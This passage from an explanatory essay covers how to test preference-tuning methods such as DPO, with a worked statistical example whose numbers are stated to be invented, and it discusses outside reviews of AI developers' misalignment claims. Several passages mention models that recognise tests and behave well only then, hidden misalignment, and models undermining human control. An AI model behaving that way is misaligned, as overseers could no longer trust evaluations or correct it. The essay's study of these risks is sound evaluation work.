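3. Repeat every configuration with several seeds, and check that the runs really differ. The fault that Li found had made supposedly independent runs identical, so they wrongly appeared to have no variation. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), one configuration gave a 1B Llama model a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed. That was SFT, and harmfulness rose in every run, so a single run would have shown the right direction but an unreliable size.
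4. Change the proportions of the pairs without changing the responses or labels, for example by doubling the share in which the longer response wins. In the three-response example by Gopalan and colleagues, the proportions alone decided whether DPO helped. If the better method changes with reasonable proportions, the developer can't claim that either is better in general.
5. Keep the prompts and take the responses from different teachers. This change alone nearly quadrupled sycophantic agreement in the Tülu 3 model. A method that works only with one pair of teachers may be exploiting a peculiarity of their responses.
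6. Measure behaviours that the data were not meant to teach, such as refusals, overconfidence and sycophancy. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025), for example, compares methods on diversity, generalisation and safety. Li's conclusion that the choice of algorithm is irrelevant outside the training task relies on three multiple-choice tests of science and common sense, which would miss most of the side effects in this literature.
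7. Repeat the tests after each later stage of training. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, the low variation between seeds after DPO did not reliably last through subsequent reinforcement learning, where DPO's effect depended on the model and the measure. A conclusion about the model after DPO may therefore not hold for the model that users get.

Testing every combination of two methods, three datasets, three seeds, three sets of proportions and two pairs of teachers would require 108 runs. The developer could instead change the proportions and the teachers separately, on only one of the datasets, which reduces the total to 36. Eighteen of these runs compare the methods on the three unaltered datasets.

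### An example with 18 runs

Suppose method A is ordinary DPO and method B is a new variant. In the table, A's means match the Llama scores that Djuhera and colleagues obtained with the Tülu 3 data, the ORPO mix and UltraFeedback. All the other numbers are invented, using a seed-to-seed variation of about 0.6 points, which is what Li measured in three DPO runs with a 1.5B model.

| Dataset | A, three seeds | B, three seeds | Mean of A | Mean of B | Gain |
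|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.4, 54.0, 54.6 | 54.5, 54.9, 55.6 | 54.0 | 55.0 | +1.0 |
| 2 | 51.5, 52.2, 52.6 | 51.2, 51.6, 52.3 | 52.1 | 51.7 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 50.8, 51.3, 52.1 | 51.0, 51.7, 52.1 | 51.4 | 51.6 | +0.2 |

A developer who used only dataset 1 would report a gain of one point. Even there, the result is uncertain. The standard deviation between seeds, pooled over all six configurations, is 0.58, so the difference between two means of three runs has a standard error of

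0.58 × √(2/3) ≈ 0.47.

The 95% interval for the gain on dataset 1 therefore runs from about 0 to 2.0 points.

Across the three datasets, the average gain is only 0.27. How uncertain this figure is depends on the claim. For a claim about these three datasets alone, only the variation between seeds matters, and the interval is 0.27 ± 0.60. For a claim about the method, the three datasets stand in for all those that other developers might use. The gains of 1.0, −0.4 and 0.2 have a standard deviation of 0.70, and with only three values the interval is

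0.27 ± 4.30 × 0.70/√3, or about −1.5 to 2.0.

The experiment therefore doesn't show which method is better in general. It also doesn't show that B's advantage depends on the dataset, since seeds alone would make the three gains differ by about 0.47.

The choice of dataset affects the score more than the choice of method does. Switching from dataset 3 to dataset 1 raises method A's score by 2.6 points, nearly ten times B's average gain. Comparisons within a row avoid this problem because both methods use the same data, but comparisons between papers that use different datasets can mislead. Someone comparing A's result on dataset 1 with B's on dataset 2 would conclude that A is better by 2.3 points, when most of that difference comes from the data.

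Extra runs are more useful on new datasets than with new seeds on the same datasets. If the estimated variation is right, even unlimited seeds on these three datasets would narrow the interval for the method to about ±1.3 points. Adding two datasets with three seeds each, for a total of 30 runs, would narrow it to about ±0.9. Three seeds also give a poor estimate of the variation. In Li's experiments with DPO at 1.5B, the standard deviation was 0.61 in one set of three runs and 2.27 in another of five.

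### What outside reviewers conclude about alignment training

Developers also use their training methods as evidence that a particular model is safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are "very unlikely" to have severe hidden misalignment that affects their behaviour in general. It supports this with four narrower claims.

| Evidence | Anthropic's judgment of such misalignment |
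|---|---|
| Experience with earlier models | Unlikely |
| Experiments with deliberately harmful training | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training these models received | Somewhat unlikely |
| Tests of the finished models | Unlikely |

Anthropic therefore treats the training process as weaker evidence than tests of the finished models. Its overall conclusion is also stronger than any one of the four claims, so it depends on their combined support. That support is weaker if the claims could be wrong for the same reason, for example if both the earlier and current models behaved well because they recognised the tests.

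METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an outside review of this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

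An argument from limited capabilities weakens as models become more capable, while evidence about a training method could in principle carry over to the next model. The review is therefore a reason to test methods more rigorously, but it is only indirect evidence about preference tuning. Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report and ran no experiments on its training. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, although it made no redactions.

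Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that when companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, outsiders can't easily tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. A comparison of two alignment methods has the same weakness if the developer tests both on benchmarks that resemble the training data. Cotra adds that the field has no settled methods for measuring whether powerful models would try to undermine human control.

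### Objections to testing the method

Repeating a full test plan on the largest models would be very expensive, and none of these comparisons went beyond 14B. Small models need only a modest amount of computing. Li's study of about 240 runs took roughly 235 hours on H100 graphics processors, or about an hour per run, so 36 similar runs would take about a day and a half on one processor. Larger preference datasets would take longer, but every run can start from the same pretrained model, so the developer doesn't have to repeat pretraining. AI agents can also do some of the work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents proposed fixes for ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy, and tested each fix with about 30 minutes of training on one processor. The best fixes outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers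 who had up to eight hours each.

A developer who can do only one full-size training run can still test the resulting model. They should then limit their claim to that model, or state that their evidence for the method comes from smaller models.

A more serious objection is that small trials may not predict what happens in large models. The agents' best fixes still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as the one they were developed on. But Li's ranking of methods changed between 1.5B and 7B parameters, which is also a factor of 4.7. Both results can hold because a method can still work on a larger model but no longer outperform another method. Gorbatovski and colleagues likewise found a difference between pairwise and pointwise losses at 7–8B that was unclear at 3B. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its own risk assessment that relevant capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly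 with scale.

Small trials are therefore better at refuting a general claim than at proving one. If a method's advantage disappears on a 3B model when the teachers change, the claim that the method is better regardless of the data is false. Even if the advantage holds through every change at 3B, the developer still has to check it at larger sizes. Running the full plan at two small sizes and a reduced version at a third would show whether the advantage grows or shrinks with model size, although it couldn't rule out a sudden change beyond the largest size tested.

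A third view is that none of this matters if developers test the final model well, since users interact with the model and not the method. This is mostly right when deciding whether to release a particular model, because tests of the final model include the effects of every training stage, and experiments on smaller models can't replace them.

Final tests can miss behaviours that nobody thought to measure, as with the GPT-4o update, or that appear only in certain contexts, as with OLMo 2 and formatting instructions. Experiments on the method can show which behaviours to test. If changing the teachers in a small trial alters how often the model refuses requests, the developer knows to test refusals in the final model.

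Models may also recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI acknowledges that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests, and expects more capable models to be more aware of their situation. Small models are probably less affected, which is an advantage of testing a method on them. But if the method makes larger models behave well only when they detect a test, trials on small models may not reveal this.

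OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Monitoring during training could catch a change at the stage that introduced it, when the developer can still return to the previous checkpoint and alter the data. A test of the final model can reveal the same change, but the developer then has to work out which of several stages caused it.
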